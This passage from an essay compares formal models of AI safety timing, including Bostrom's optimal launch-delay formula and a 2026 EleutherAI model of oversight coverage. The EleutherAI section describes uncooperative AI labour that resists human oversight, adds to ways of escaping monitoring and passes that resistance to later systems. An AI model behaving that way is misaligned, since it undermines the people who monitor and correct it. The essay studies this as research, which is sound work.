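In the 2022 model, the preparedness needed for a 50 percent chance of success is the same whenever AI arrives. With a safety tax, that requirement would change as AI improves, and there would be several dates to prepare for. But Cotton-Barratt draws the shape of the tax by judgment and gives no equations for turning it into a schedule.

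EleutherAI, an AI research group, published a model in 2026 that does put part of this link into equations. It divides the AI labour that builds new AI into a cooperative pool and an uncooperative pool, which resists human oversight and tends to pass that resistance on to later systems. The fraction of misbehaviour that oversight covers is

O = m / (m + e)

where *m* is the stock of methods for detecting and fixing misbehaviour and *e* is the stock of ways to escape them. People and cooperative AI add to *m*. Uncooperative AI adds to *e*, as does automation itself, because there is more to watch.

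In the central case, the uncooperative pool starts at 5 percent of AI labour and settles at about 25 percent. EleutherAI treats anything above 10 percent as high risk. The share would stay below 10 percent with about three times as much monitoring, or if known problems were fixed about six times as fast.

The model partly supplies the missing link between AI progress and safety, since AI labour can now help or hinder safety, and safety measures that discard uncooperative work slow overall progress. But it measures time by the growth of AI labour and does not convert that growth into calendar time, so it cannot show how many months safety work would delay more powerful AI. It also holds human labour constant and sets safety effort at fixed rates, which leaves out the choice of when to do more safety work.

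One result that still bears on timing is that changing only the human inputs, such as how good people are at monitoring, does not alter the long-run share of uncooperative AI. Monitoring methods built today continue to work, but their weight relative to newer methods and newer failures halves each time AI labour doubles. EleutherAI puts that doubling time at five months. By comparison, the default half-life of research in the 2022 model is 23 years.

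Early human research might still help by halving the rate at which cooperative work accidentally produces uncooperative AI. EleutherAI assumes a constant rate of about 6 percent, and halving it would keep the central case below 10 percent. But EleutherAI has no data on what that reduction would cost, and it lists the constant rate as a limitation.

### Choosing when AI arrives

The spending models take the arrival date as given, but *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) treats it as the decision. The working paper asks how long a delay before launching superintelligence would be best for people alive today. In the model, they have an average of 40 years left to live, but after a successful launch they would have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old and live for about another 1,400 years. A launch after *t* years kills everyone with probability p₀ × e^(−rt), where p₀ is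 the risk today and *r* is the rate at which safety work reduces it.

The best delay is

t = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

where m₀ is 1/40, the yearly death rate before launch, and m₁ is 1/1,400, the rate afterwards. If the result is negative, the best choice is to launch at once. Putting the best delay back into the risk formula gives the risk at which to launch:

(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r)

A higher initial risk means a longer wait, but it doesn't change the acceptable risk at the end of the wait.

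| Yearly fall in risk | Highest risk at which to launch | Delay if the risk starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | none |
| 3% | 44% | 4.4 years |
| 10% | 19% | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 3% | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1% | 1.7 years |

The delay is longest when safety improves at a moderate speed. Waiting achieves little if safety improves very slowly, and a short wait is enough if it improves very fast.

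The acceptable risks are so high because the calculation gives no weight to future generations. A critic on a forum objects that humanity does not decide about extinction this way. Bostrom leaves future generations for another paper, and notes that very long delays can be best if those generations count.

A more detailed version separates safety progress before and after a capable system exists. In this version, progress is moderate beforehand because researchers have to study weaker systems. Once they can test the real system and use it to help with their work, progress is very rapid for some weeks or months, fast for about a year, and then slower. For a wide range of inputs, the best plan is to pause for between a few months and a few years once the system exists. If decision-makers can also change when the system is built, they should often speed up the earlier phase to reach the rapid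 progress sooner.

This may be compatible with Cook and Corlouer, who expect money to buy very little extra research in the last months before AI arrives. Research in that period could be fast and still depend mostly on who has access to the system and what they already know.

In Bostrom's model, the phase determines the rate of safety progress, and spending more can't raise it. His decision-maker chooses only the date, while the funder in the 2022 model chooses only how much to spend. Gan's 2026 model of a single AI company comes closer to combining the two choices, because computing power used for safety is unavailable for capability research, so safety work delays more powerful AI.

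Combining disaster and rescue in one discount rate causes problems once the launch date is a choice. Suppose the aim is to maximize the chance of success, as in the 2022 model, and safety work reduces the risk from AI by 10 percent a year. If the 2 percent discount represents other catastrophes, waiting is dangerous, and the best time to launch is when the risk from AI has fallen to 16 percent. If it represents rescue by other people, waiting does not reduce the chance of success, so the best plan is to wait until somebody has solved the problem.

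Bostrom's last model also lets decision-makers learn from safety tests. They run a new test each time safety work has reduced the risk by another 20 percent, and the system fails each test with a probability equal to its current risk. The model yields a policy of launching early if the system keeps passing and late if it keeps failing. Like Arrow and Fisher's planner, these decision-makers expect new information and act on it.

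### Whether equations make gaps easier to find

A defender of the timing models could reply that an equation at least lets people say exactly where a factor is missing. Ord ended his essay by allowing that he might have missed a major effect, but he didn't indicate where it might be. Cook and Corlouer could name the term that would represent outside research and the function that would let influence change the date.

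When Cotton-Barratt announced the 2015 report on the forum LessWrong, a commenter asked whether its definition of p(X), the probability of facing problem X, assumed a sudden jump to superhuman AI. If not, the commenter suggested, the report should also consider how likely dangerous AI would be once particular advances had happened. Cotton-Barratt's later essay on the safety tax deals with a similar issue.

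The reply works less well for merged quantities. The same symbol for research could stand for papers alone or for papers, people and AI models, and readers can tell which only from the verbal definition. Cook and Corlouer's list of limitations includes neither this merger nor the absence of course setting.

Work on the gaps that Cook and Corlouer did list in their 2022 article seems to have come mostly from other lines of research. Bostrom cites a 2021 model by Binder that treated the launch date as a choice more than a year before the 2022 article listed this as an omission. Bostrom's bibliography includes neither that article nor the timing papers by Ord and Cotton-Barratt. EleutherAI compares its model to the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, and Cotton-Barratt's essay grew out of a general analysis of dangerous technologies. In 2021, Dickens had already included the value of money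 left after AI arrives, which Cook and Corlouer later suggested as an extension. The spending models still seem to lack a term for outside research, which Cook and Corlouer considered the most important gap.

The researchers tried one extension, in which new donors arrive over time, but early experiments made them doubt that it would change their advice much. The clearest case of the model prompting further work is the rerun with uncertain inputs, which they added five weeks after publication, prompted by a conversation with one reader and a comment from another. Readers may have found it easier to question the inputs than to rebuild the equations.

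The models may also have had more influence than citations show. Bostrom thanks Ord and Cotton-Barratt for comments, so ideas from their earlier work may have reached the 2026 paper through conversation.
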